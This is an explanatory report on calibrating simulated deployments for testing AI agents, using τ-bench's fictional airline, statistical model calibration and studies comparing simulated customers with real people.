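# Calibrating realistic simulations of deployment for testing AI agents, and what it costs in generality

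## What a simulated deployment is and what it means to calibrate one

A simulated deployment is an artificial workplace where developers test an AI agent before it does real work. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools, so it can look up and change records as well as write text. Its deployment is the setting where it will work, including the users, tools, data and rules. The simulation uses the real agent but replaces everything around it with stand-ins, so its mistakes harm nobody.

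An airline might want an agent to handle customers' messages about their bookings. When a customer asks to move a flight, the agent has to identify the customer, look up the reservation, read the airline's rules, and then make the change or explain why it can't. The rules forbid changes to basic economy tickets, so the agent should refuse those requests and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The airline would want to know how often the agent gets such cases wrong before any customer depends on it.

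*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind. It simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach these records only through 13 tools, six of which can change them, and it receives a policy document with rules on baggage, payment, changes and cancellations. A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. The instruction sets out who the customer is, what they want and sometimes their mood (one shopper in the companion retail test is "in debt and sad today, but very brief"). When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, completed about 35 per cent of the 50 airline tasks.

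That percentage applies to a fictional airline. Whether a real airline should expect the same percentage from the same agent depends on how closely the invented customers, records and rules match its own.

### What a tester has to simulate

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such test environments, formally defines an environment as a set of hidden states, a set of actions open to the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a rule for what the agent gets to see, and a reward. For the airline, the hidden state is the content of the reservation system and what the customer knows and wants. The agent acts by sending messages and calling tools. In τ-bench, ordinary program code determines how the database changes and always gives the same result for the same call. The customer's behavior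 is random because a language model writes each reply afresh.

The definition has no term for how often each starting situation arises, though in a deployment this can greatly affect the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent handles 90 per cent of baggage questions correctly and 40 per cent of flight changes. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if four in five customers ask about baggage and the rest want to change a flight, but only 50 per cent of the time if those proportions are reversed. Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks by hand and gave each the same weight in the average. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the mix of tasks would match an airline's actual requests only by chance.

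Simulated users need more than a request, because real customers vary in patience, wording and how much information they volunteer, and some have to do things themselves. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench with 114 telecom tasks in which both the user and the agent can operate tools, as happens in technical support.

Testers commonly simulate an agent's tools in one of two ways. They can write working code that runs on an invented database, as in τ-bench, or use a tool simulator, a program (often another language model) that makes up the tool's replies. Writing the code takes more labour but gives more consistent replies.

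Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, add two items that a single-agent test easily omits. The first is the other agents and the messaging channels and shared databases that connect them. The airline's agent might, for example, hand refund cases to a separate agent. The second is the guardrails: access controls, monitoring, and procedures for stepping in, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund above a certain sum. They also advise testing the agent in exactly the configuration it will have in use, since a reworded prompt or an extra tool in effect makes it a different agent.

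All this takes work, and the airline could instead put the agent in front of a few customers and watch. Li and colleagues give the usual reasons against relying on that: cost, safety, privacy, and the inability to rerun a real situation. Rerunning matters because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and estimated the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight attempts. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61 per cent of the time on a single attempt and about 25 per cent of the time on all eight. Live traffic would probably not have revealed this inconsistency, because customers don't bring the same problem eight times.

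### Fidelity, calibration and the calibration check

Fidelity, or realism, is how closely a simulation resembles real settings in its detail and behaviour. Li and colleagues distinguish it from correctness. A simulated task may run without error and have a valid solution while its tools and users behave unlike real ones. For example, a simulated booking system that always answers instantly and never fails would be correct but low in fidelity. They also judge that methods for checking correctness have matured, whereas the study of fidelity "remains preliminary".

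A simulation can have high fidelity without representing any particular airline. To make it represent one, the tester has to calibrate it, that is, fit its adjustable parts to data from the deployment. These parts would include the share of messages about each kind of request, the share of customers who leave out their booking number, and the rate at which the reservation system times out, all of which the airline's logs could supply. Other adjustable parts are text, such as the instruction that tells a language model how to play an impatient customer, and methods for fitting text to data are less settled than methods for fitting numbers.

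The vocabulary comes from the engineering of computer models. *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis* (Trucano, Swiler and colleagues, 2006) describes calibration in its simplest form as adjusting a model's parameters until it agrees as well as possible with a set of data. It describes validation as measuring how far to believe the model's predictions, again by comparing them with data. Engineers who simulate power supplies for computing have the same need as the airline. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) notes that designers typically build simulations for broad use, and that accurate predictions for a specific context often require fitting the simulation to observations from that context.

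A good fit is weak evidence by itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that one can often calibrate a flexible model to a dataset even when the model's structure is wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of the airline's customers abandon the conversation because the reservation system is slow. A tester who does not know the cause can match the 30 per cent in the logs by making the simulated customers more impatient. The simulation will then keep predicting abandoned conversations after the airline has replaced the slow system, and it may reward an agent for curt replies that real customers would dislike.

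So the tester needs a calibration check, which compares simulated results with deployment data not used in the fitting. The airline could calibrate on the logs for January to March and check against April. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) requires the two sets of data to be disjoint, because otherwise the check is not independent of the fit. *Automatic Reuse, Adaption, and Execution of Simulation Experiments via Provenance Patterns* (2021) recommends recalibrating a model after every change before validating it again, and revising the model itself if it will not fit. For the airline, switching to a newer language model to play the customer is such a change. A check against April may still miss the impatient-customer error if the reservation system was just as slow that month. The check is most useful when the withheld data come from somewhat different conditions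 than the data used for fitting.

"Calibration" has another meaning that is common in machine learning and easy to confuse with this one. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, carry this idea over to simulated users. They sort tasks into six levels of difficulty and compute

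ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with human users at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations that fall at that level. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and zero means that the two rates agree at every level. When Seshadri and colleagues call simulated users miscalibrated, they mean that these rates disagree. They had not tried to fit the simulated user to the people in their study. In the terms used here, their figure is the outcome of a calibration check on an unfitted simulation, and "calibration" from now on means the fitting.

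### External and ecological validity

External validity is whether a finding holds for people, tasks and situations other than those tested. Suppose the airline's agent gives in to simulated customers who insist on a forbidden refund. External validity concerns whether it would also give in if a different language model played the customer, or if it worked for a shop instead of an airline. Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns whether the finding holds in the real setting of use, here the airline's own service desk. Generality is a separate quantity, the range of deployments about which a simulation's results are informative. A simulation could predict failures very well at one airline but poorly at another.

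Psychologists have argued over the term "ecological validity" for decades. Egon Brunswik, who coined it, meant the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, such as between hair colour and age. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain that he worried experiments distorted these correlations. In the rat studies of his day, food might always be behind a black door and never behind a white one, whereas cues in nature are seldom perfect. He proposed representative design, in which researchers define the situations to which a result should apply and then sample from them. *Keep it real* recounts his complaint that psychologists sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations. Later writers used "ecological validity" to mean resemblance to real life. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, also from 2020, Holleman and colleagues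 argue that this use is too vague to settle anything, because "the real world" has no defined contents, and that researchers should name the context they care about. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both senses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment.

This report uses the later sense and follows Holleman and colleagues' condition by always naming the deployment that serves as the real setting. Brunswik's worry still applies to simulated customers. If every simulated customer entitled to a refund states the reason in the first message, an agent can do well by looking for that sentence, and it will then fail real customers who mention the reason late or not at all.

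### Why testers add realism, and what the Gradient Institute says it costs

Reid and colleagues list five simplifications in simulations that make testing feasible but limit external validity. Testers may examine one kind of agent in isolation and so miss failures that arise only between agents, such as several agents built on similar models all making the same mistake. They may offer only a few tools, which hides an inability to choose among many. They may use toy scenarios, but an agent's greed in a stylised bargaining game may not carry over to a negotiation with higher stakes and less clear rules. Short runs miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another, and tidy, structured inputs hide trouble with the messier inputs of real work.

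Reid and colleagues are concerned with systems of several agents, but most of the list fits the single airline agent in τ-bench, which has 13 tools and serves one customer at a time. Yao and colleagues reworded each customer's instruction, after trial runs, until only one outcome was possible under the rules. They say they designed the simplest schemas, tools and policies they could. This simplicity lets a program score every conversation quickly and without human judgement, because there is only one correct final database. It also means an agent can do well without ever meeting a customer whose wishes are unclear or change halfway. Li and colleagues make the same point about synthetic environments in general, where strong results may not carry over to more complex real tasks.

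The natural response is to add what is missing, which makes the simulation more complex. Reid and colleagues write that as complexity grows, simulations "can increasingly resemble a realistic system in general" while becoming harder to calibrate to a particular real deployment. This is the subject's central problem, and they regard it as a possible barrier to external validity, especially ecological validity.

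In the airline example, the testers add delayed flights, distressed passengers and a separate refund agent, which makes the transcripts read more like an airline's correspondence. To make them resemble this particular airline's correspondence, the testers also need to match its rate of delays, the way its passengers write when they are upset, and the habits of its refund agent, none of which the simpler version required.

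Reid and colleagues offer no experiment, derivation or citation for the claim. It is a single sentence in a guide for organisations, just before their advice to multiply simulated failure rates by a safety factor. The statistics of computer models does give reasons to believe the claim. Testing it directly would mean building several simulations of one deployment, each more detailed than the last, calibrating them all on the same data and comparing their errors in a calibration check. The wording also allows exceptions, because a simulation that is "harder to calibrate" is not necessarily worse once calibrated. An airline with years of detailed logs might fit an elaborate simulation well, while one about to open its first service desk has no logs to fit even a simple one.

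## Why added realism makes a simulation harder to fit to one deployment

### Too few conversations for each number

Suppose the airline has 400 logged conversations and wants its simulated customers to give up as often as its real ones. In the simplest simulation, every customer has the same chance of giving up, so the tester has one number to fit. If half of the 400 real customers gave up, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for that number is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 5 percentage points either way.

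Real customers give up for reasons, so the tester makes the chance of giving up depend on six yes/no features: whether the customer is upset, has written before about the same problem, has left out the booking number, flies within two days, holds a basic economy ticket, and has already had one refusal from the agent. Six features make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, each with its own rate. If the logs fall evenly across them, each combination has about six conversations and the margin of error on its rate is about 39 points. To get the margin back to 5 points for every combination, the airline would need about 25,000 conversations, and more in practice because some combinations are rare.

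Most of the 64 numbers describe interactions between features. In *Mind the hubris*, a critique of ever more detailed models, Puy and Saltelli (2022) count the possible interactions among k parameters as 2ᵏ − k − 1, which is 57 when k is six. The other seven numbers are a baseline rate and the separate effect of each feature. If the tester assumes that the features don't interact, so that being upset raises the chance of giving up by the same amount whatever else is true, only those seven remain. The margin in each cell then shrinks to about 13 points, provided the features are equally common and unrelated to one another. Allowing interactions between pairs of features, but not among three or more, gives 22 numbers and a margin of about 23 points. But the assumption that features don't interact may be false. A refusal might matter much more to an upset customer than to a calm one, and the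 tester could not detect this from the narrower margins.

The added detail neither helps nor hurts an airline that wants only the overall share of customers who give up. If the simulation draws its cells in the same proportions as the logs, the errors in the 64 rates largely cancel, and the simulated share is still within about 5 points of the true share.

The estimates become less precise when the airline asks about something narrower. Upset customers who fly within two days and have left out their booking number account for about 50 of the 400 conversations, so the margin for that subgroup is about 14 points. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If the logs contain eight serious mistakes, a rate of 2 per cent, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent. Those eight mistakes can fall in at most eight of the 64 cells, so at least 56 cells show none, and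 the tester cannot tell from the logs which of those are safe.

A new agent can also change how often each cell occurs. Whether a customer has already had a refusal depends partly on the agent, and a stricter agent might put a quarter of all conversations into a cell that held six of the original 400. That cell's margin of 39 points would then add about 10 points of uncertainty to the overall average, because the logs determined the average only for the mix of cases the old agent produced. People build these simulations mainly to test agents they haven't deployed yet, so this is probably the most important exception to the reassuring result about averages.

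### Different settings that fit the same data

Collecting more conversations would fix that shortage, but it does not help when different settings of the simulation give the same results. Suppose the current agent fails in 2 per cent of conversations, always because it handles a reservation-system time-out badly. The tester can adjust how often the simulated system times out and how confusing the time-outs are. If time-outs occur in 10 per cent of conversations, each with a clear error message, the agent mishandles 20 per cent of the time-outs and fails in 2 per cent of all conversations. If time-outs occur in only 4 per cent of conversations but without an error message, the agent mishandles half of them and again fails in 2 per cent of all conversations.

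A record of failures fits both settings, and would still fit both if it covered a million conversations. Now the airline tries a new agent that mishandles 10 per cent of time-outs, with or without a message. The simulation forecasts a failure rate of 1 per cent if time-outs are set to be frequent and 0.4 per cent if they are set to be rare.

Hydrologists call this problem equifinality. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) uses the word to mean that a system has many acceptable representations that cannot easily be ruled out with the available observations. He reports that in any reasonably complex model, good fits are common far from the best-fitting set of parameters, and that the best-fitting set may change when the calibration data change. In one of his examples, a soil acidification model with 12 parameters, many randomly drawn sets of values fit the measurements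 acceptably.

Beven also explains that realism makes the problem worse, because each added process brings more parameters to calibrate, often without new data. In the airline's case, the tester might add a chance that the customer notices the mistake and asks again. The failure rate then depends on three unknowns, and many more combinations of their values produce a rate of 2 per cent.

He responds by keeping every setting that fits acceptably and reporting the range of their predictions. Other hydrologists prefer to look for better ways to find a single best setting, and statisticians have criticised his method because its measure of an acceptable fit is subjective and it has no formal description of the model's errors. For the airline, "0.4 to 1 per cent" is still more useful than either figure alone, though the true rate could lie outside that range if time-outs in reality are rarer still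 or the agent sometimes fails for another reason.

A simpler simulation would not necessarily do better. If its only adjustable part were an overall failure rate, it would fit the logs without ambiguity, but it could not forecast anything about the new agent because it would contain no time-outs for the agent to mishandle. The detailed simulation at least shows the tester what to find out, which is how often time-outs occur. Here that is easy, since the reservation system probably keeps its own record of them. A few days of that record would settle the question, while a million more conversations would not. If the record shows time-outs in 4 per cent of conversations, the tester can rule out the setting with frequent time-outs.

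### Errors that no setting removes

The discussion so far assumes that the simulation has the right parts and that the tester doesn't know the right values for them. In practice, some parts will be missing or wrong, so no choice of values will make the simulation match the deployment. The error that remains with the best values is called the model discrepancy.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, set out the standard treatment, an equation in which this error has a term of its own. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a lecture on the subject, writes it as

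zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

For the airline, zᵢ could be the failure rate observed in week i, and xᵢ the known conditions of that week, such as the number of delayed flights. The term η(xᵢ, θ) is the failure rate the simulation gives under those conditions with its unknown settings at θ. The discrepancy δ(xᵢ) is the gap between the simulated rate and the airline's true rate under the same conditions, and εᵢ is chance variation in the observed rate. Because δ depends on x, the equation allows for a simulation that is accurate in quiet weeks but underestimates the failure rate in busy ones.

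Ordinary fitting leaves δ out and treats every difference between simulation and data as random error. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrate the effect with a simple machine that turns effort x into work, modelled as a straight line, βx. The true value of β is 0.65, the rate at which the machine converts effort when effort is very low. At higher effort the real machine loses some work to friction, so its output, 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), falls slightly below the line. O'Hagan's lecture gives these estimates of β from fitting the straight line, with their stated uncertainty in brackets.

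| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The fit can change only the slope. Because the real curve bends downwards, the best-fitting slope is too low, and it is lower still when the observations come from higher effort. More data make the estimate of this slope more precise but don't remove the error, because the model has the wrong shape. With 91 observations between 2 and 6, the estimate is off by about 17 times its stated uncertainty (the figure in brackets), so a tester who looked only at that figure would be very confident in a wrong estimate.

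Wrong parameters do the most harm when someone uses them to predict beyond the data. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up and then cools. A simulator fitted to 91 readings from early in the heating predicts a peak temperature of about 19.4, but the true peak is 12.2.

Kennedy and O'Hagan address this by estimating δ together with θ. They model δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which similar conditions tend to have similar discrepancies. For the simple machine, this works well within the range of the observations, and predictions there improve with more data. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, as it should, but it still misses 0.65. O'Hagan attributes this to a form of equifinality. For any value of θ, some δ makes the simulator's output plus δ match reality perfectly, so the data alone cannot determine how much of the error comes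 from θ and how much from δ.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. In the lecture's version, they assumed that it is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort increases, as one would expect of friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) also calls the Kennedy–O'Hagan model unidentifiable, and proposes another way of describing the discrepancy that makes the parameters recoverable under mild conditions. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) reports a more encouraging result from fitting a simple model of blood flow to artificial data generated by a fuller one. Without a discrepancy term, the error in one parameter, the resistance, grew as the two models diverged. With the term, the stated uncertainty was reasonable throughout. How much the term helps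 seems to depend on how much the modeller already knows about the system and the likely form of the error.

Added realism can remove discrepancy completely, as including friction does in the model of the machine. But the model then has two parameters to fit, and O'Hagan remarks that even here it takes a lot of data to see any curve. More detail helps if it represents what was missing and if the data can fix its values. Otherwise it adds parameters that can absorb the error. If the tester who mistook the effects of a slow reservation system for impatience added settings for customers' mood and for how well they follow instructions, there would be several ways to match the share of abandoned conversations. Each would give a different forecast of what happens when the airline replaces the system.

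The errors left after calibration can show that a simulation is missing something. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when these errors form a smooth or correlated pattern across the known conditions. The airline could sort its weeks by the number of delayed flights. If the simulation's predictions are too optimistic in every week with many delays, it probably lacks something that delays cause, such as long queues or passengers stranded overnight.

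Agent testers can adopt this reasoning more easily than the procedure itself. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter on the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach, assumes a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, and notes that random simulators have been studied far less. A language model playing a customer is random. Many of its settings are also text, and it isn't obvious when two instructions for playing an impatient customer are close together. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, which have a true value, from tuning parameters, which modellers adjust only to improve the fit. The time-out rate is a physical parameter, while the wording of the customer's instruction is a tuning parameter. A good fit to the old agent's conversations therefore doesn't guarantee how the simulated customer will behave when a new agent takes the conversation in a different direction.

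### A deployment that changes during the fitting

The airline collects 200 conversations a day, so 400 take two days, but the 25,000 that the tester wanted for the 64 cells take about four months. Fares, seasons and staff all change in that time. If the share of customers who give up rises by two points a month, the four-month average will be about four points behind the current rate by the end. That lag is almost as large as the 5-point margin that the extra data were supposed to achieve. Collecting over a shorter period would give more current data but wider margins.

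A detailed simulation also has more parts that can go out of date. Suppose each part has a 5 per cent chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. After a month, a simulation with three parts has an 86 per cent chance of still being up to date, and one with twenty parts has a 36 per cent chance. Reid and colleagues extend the advice about recalibrating after a change to cover language models that judge transcripts. They say testers should compare these models with human judges again whenever the tasks or the underlying models change.

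Detail can also be an advantage here. When the airline introduces a new baggage rule, the tester can edit only that rule, whereas a tester whose simulation has only an overall failure rate has to wait for new logs. The trouble comes mostly from changes nobody reports to the tester. For example, customers might learn from one another, or from dealing with the agent itself, that a certain phrase gets them a refund.

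### Evidence from other detailed models

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, examined whether added detail makes a model's results more or less certain. They give each uncertain parameter a range of possible values, draw from these ranges many times, and measure how widely the results spread. They then divide the variance of the results among the parameters and their interactions. With three parameters the shares add up as

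S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1

where S₁ is the share due to parameter 1 alone and S₁₂ is the share due to the interaction of parameters 1 and 2. From these shares they calculate a model's "effective dimensions", of which there are two. One is the number of parameters that matter, meaning those that account for more than 5 per cent of the variance by themselves and through their interactions. The other is the depth of the interactions, meaning the largest number of parameters that have to be considered jointly to explain 99 per cent of the variance.

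Puy and colleagues generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 kinds of curve, varying the number of parameters and the depth of interaction. Uncertainty tended to rise when they added parameters and interactions together, and also when they kept 15 parameters and only made the interactions deeper. It did not necessarily rise when they added parameters without the deepest interactions. This agrees with the 64-cell calculation, where interactions accounted for most of the numbers to be fitted.

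They also studied models built for practical use. One follows radioactive material from a waste store through a protective buffer and the surrounding ground into drinking water. One parameter mattered in the waste store, two in the buffer, five in the ground and six in the drinking water, and uncertainty grew most between the buffer and the ground. Another model estimates how much water farmers withdraw to irrigate a crop. One of its inputs is the water that a reference crop loses to the air. About 50 equations exist for this input, and two of the most used can differ by a factor of two or more. When they chose between those two at random, the estimate became far more uncertain than with either alone, although the number of parameters that mattered rose only from five to six.

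Part of the explanation is geometrical. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) considers independent variables that are each equally likely to be low, central or high. With six of them, the chance that all are central is 1 in 729. So a tester who gives every unknown setting its most plausible value simulates a combination that rarely occurs. Puy and Saltelli add that interactions tend to take effect when several parameters are extreme at once, and that such combinations make up a growing share of the possibilities as the number of parameters increases.

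These results support Reid and colleagues' claim only indirectly. Unusual combinations of settings don't always produce unusual results, because a high value of one setting can offset a low value of another, as happens with the overall average in the airline example. In the nuclear-waste model, the stages predict different quantities. The amount of radioactivity that leaves the buffer is easier to predict than the dose people eventually receive, but this doesn't show that adding detail worsens a forecast of the same quantity. Puy and colleagues also illustrate the effect with three increasingly detailed epidemic models, which are more like a simulation that testers keep extending.

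In the irrigation example, the model with a single equation gives a narrower range because it ignores uncertainty that the other version includes: nobody knows whether that equation is the right one. The wider range may therefore better reflect what is known. Puy and Saltelli themselves warn that detailed models look falsely precise unless someone explores their possible settings. Trying ten values for each of six settings takes a million runs, even with only one simulated conversation per combination.

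Puy and colleagues concentrate on models that have no validation data, but an airline with logs has some. Its record of failures rules out every combination of time-out rate and mishandling that doesn't produce a failure rate of about 2 per cent. This narrows the range of forecasts, but more than one remains possible, as the two forecasts for the new agent showed. Their work is good evidence that unmeasured detail can make forecasts less certain, especially when the added parts interact, but it provides much less evidence about detail that comes with its own data.

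### From a poor fit to lost ecological validity

The airline can still learn from a poorly fitted simulation. If the agent confuses passengers who share a surname, that is worth knowing whichever airline the simulation resembles. A poor fit is also harmless in parts that don't affect the agent's success, such as the names of the cities the airline serves. But a poor fit elsewhere makes forecasts about a particular service desk less reliable, which is why Reid and colleagues connect the difficulty of calibration with ecological validity.

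Suppose the airline will accept a failure rate of at most 0.5 per cent. The new agent passes in the setting with rare, unexplained time-outs, where it fails 0.4 per cent of the time, but not in the setting with frequent, clearly announced ones, where it fails 1 per cent of the time. Someone reading the transcripts could find both settings equally realistic, because each shows a system that some airline might well have.

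The ambiguity can even reverse the order of two agents. Suppose one agent mishandles 5 per cent of announced time-outs and 40 per cent of unannounced ones, while a competitor mishandles 15 per cent of both. If time-outs are frequent and announced, the first agent has an overall failure rate of 0.5 per cent and the competitor 1.5 per cent. If they are rare and unannounced, the rates are 1.6 per cent and 0.6 per cent. Reid and colleagues recommend a safety factor, which they would make larger for simulations of complex real settings, but it cannot correct the order because it multiplies both agents' failure rates by the same number.

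A good reply to much of this argument is that realism need not add parameters to fit. *Calibration and Sensitivity* defines calibration parameters as inputs that are unknown in reality or that nobody can control in the field, so a value the airline has measured doesn't count as one. If the tester copies the airline's fare rules, runs its booking software on a test database and takes the time-out rate from its records, the simulation becomes much more detailed without gaining a free parameter. Testers can extend this approach by replaying recorded traffic. Such detail ties the simulation to one airline, which is consistent with the biologist Richard Levins's argument that models trade generality against realism and precision, but the lost generality doesn't matter to an airline that only wants to learn about its own system.

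Measurement doesn't always supply the value a simulation needs. Beven points out that a measured variable and a modelled one can share a name without being the same quantity, as when a probe records soil moisture at one point and the model predicts an average over several metres. Similarly, the reservation system might count a time-out only after 30 seconds, while the agent's software stops waiting after ten, so the official time-out rate would be too low for the simulation. The logs also contain only what customers wrote to the agents they dealt with. The tester still has to simulate how customers would answer replies that no agent has yet given them, and the settings for that still need fitting.

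## Calibrating simulated users against real people

The simulated customer is hard to fit to data because a language model writes every message and the tester steers it mostly with text. In τ-bench, this text is the hidden instruction. In one retail instruction, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but would exchange only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The scoring program checks only the outcome, not how the customer behaved.

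A person can therefore play the customer while the instruction, agent, database and scoring stay the same. If the agent's success rate changes by more than chance would explain, the change comes from the customer. Two research groups ran this comparison in 2026.

### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to each work through four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers first removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do.

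They also ran all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. The same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The tasks may have been in the newer model's training data, so the difference doesn't show which model better simulates a real customer.

With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on the same 18 tasks with simulated customers. The calibration error (the ECE defined earlier) was 15.1, much larger than this 5-point difference, because gaps in opposite directions at different levels of difficulty don't cancel. On the hardest tasks the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only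 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

### How sorting the tasks affects the error

The conclusion about difficulty is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each possible score, from zero to five successes. But a task that the agent solves 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. The "hardest" tasks probably include some of these, and the agent would do better on them in a new set of runs even if the customer were still simulated. The reverse happens with tasks that scored five out of five.

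Suppose the simulated customer were perfect, so that each task had the same true success rate with it as with people. Suppose also that these rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Tasks that succeeded k times out of five would then have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Simulated successes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
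| Expected rate with people | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

The average gap between the two rates is almost 9 points. With only three tasks at each level, chance in the choice of tasks would raise the expected error to about 11. So a large part of the 15.1 could appear even if nothing were wrong with the simulated customer. The observed rates of 30.8 and 39.0 per cent are still far from the expected 14 and 57, which suggests a real difference, but each is based on only three tasks. The sorting effect would also be smaller if the agent nearly always or nearly never solved most of the tasks.

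New simulated runs after the sorting would have removed most of the problem. Seshadri and colleagues did rerun the 18 tasks, but with a prompt that told the simulated customer to be less polite, and they then sorted the tasks again. Eleven of the 18 moved to a different level, which they interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. Under the same assumption of evenly spread success rates, about 11 would have moved even with an unchanged prompt.

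### Differences between groups of users

The differences between groups of participants are better evidence, because the tasks and simulated runs were the same for every group. Seshadri and colleagues compared White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
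|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate of 50 per cent almost matches the rate for the first group but is nearly 11 points too high for the second. The difference between the two American groups remained after statistical adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old. Since the groups differ in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that dialect itself causes the failures. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

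One simulated customer may therefore not fit everybody. If the airline's passengers came equally from the two American groups, a simulated customer fitted to their combined success rate of 45 per cent would be right on average but wrong by between 5 and 6 points for each group. The airline could fit a separate simulated customer to each group, but it would need enough conversations from each.

Telling the model who it is supposed to be does not replace those conversations. For each of the three countries outside the US, Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They sorted the tasks again for each comparison, so chance probably explains some of these changes too.

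### Thirty-one simulated customers and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users on all 165 retail and airline tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States and had three of them attempt each task with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent.

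The transcripts suggest why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, given the same task, wrote complete sentences and explained that it didn't have the order number. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated customers tend to redirect the agent politely after a mistake, whereas people become blunt or call it useless.

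They summarise such differences in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 measures style, such as politeness and message length. D2 measures how much information the customer gives and how early. D3 covers uncertainty and questions, and D4 covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Eval measures how closely the model's answers to a satisfaction survey match the participants'. ECE is the calibration error again, here written as a fraction.

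Each of the four behaviour scores is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, for a score of 48. Only 1.0 per cent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's, for a score of 7. Most of these counts come from matching word lists and text patterns, so the index records that a customer wrote "instead" but not whether a mistake by the agent was the reason.

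The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another in the same way, people scored 92.7. Apart from OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

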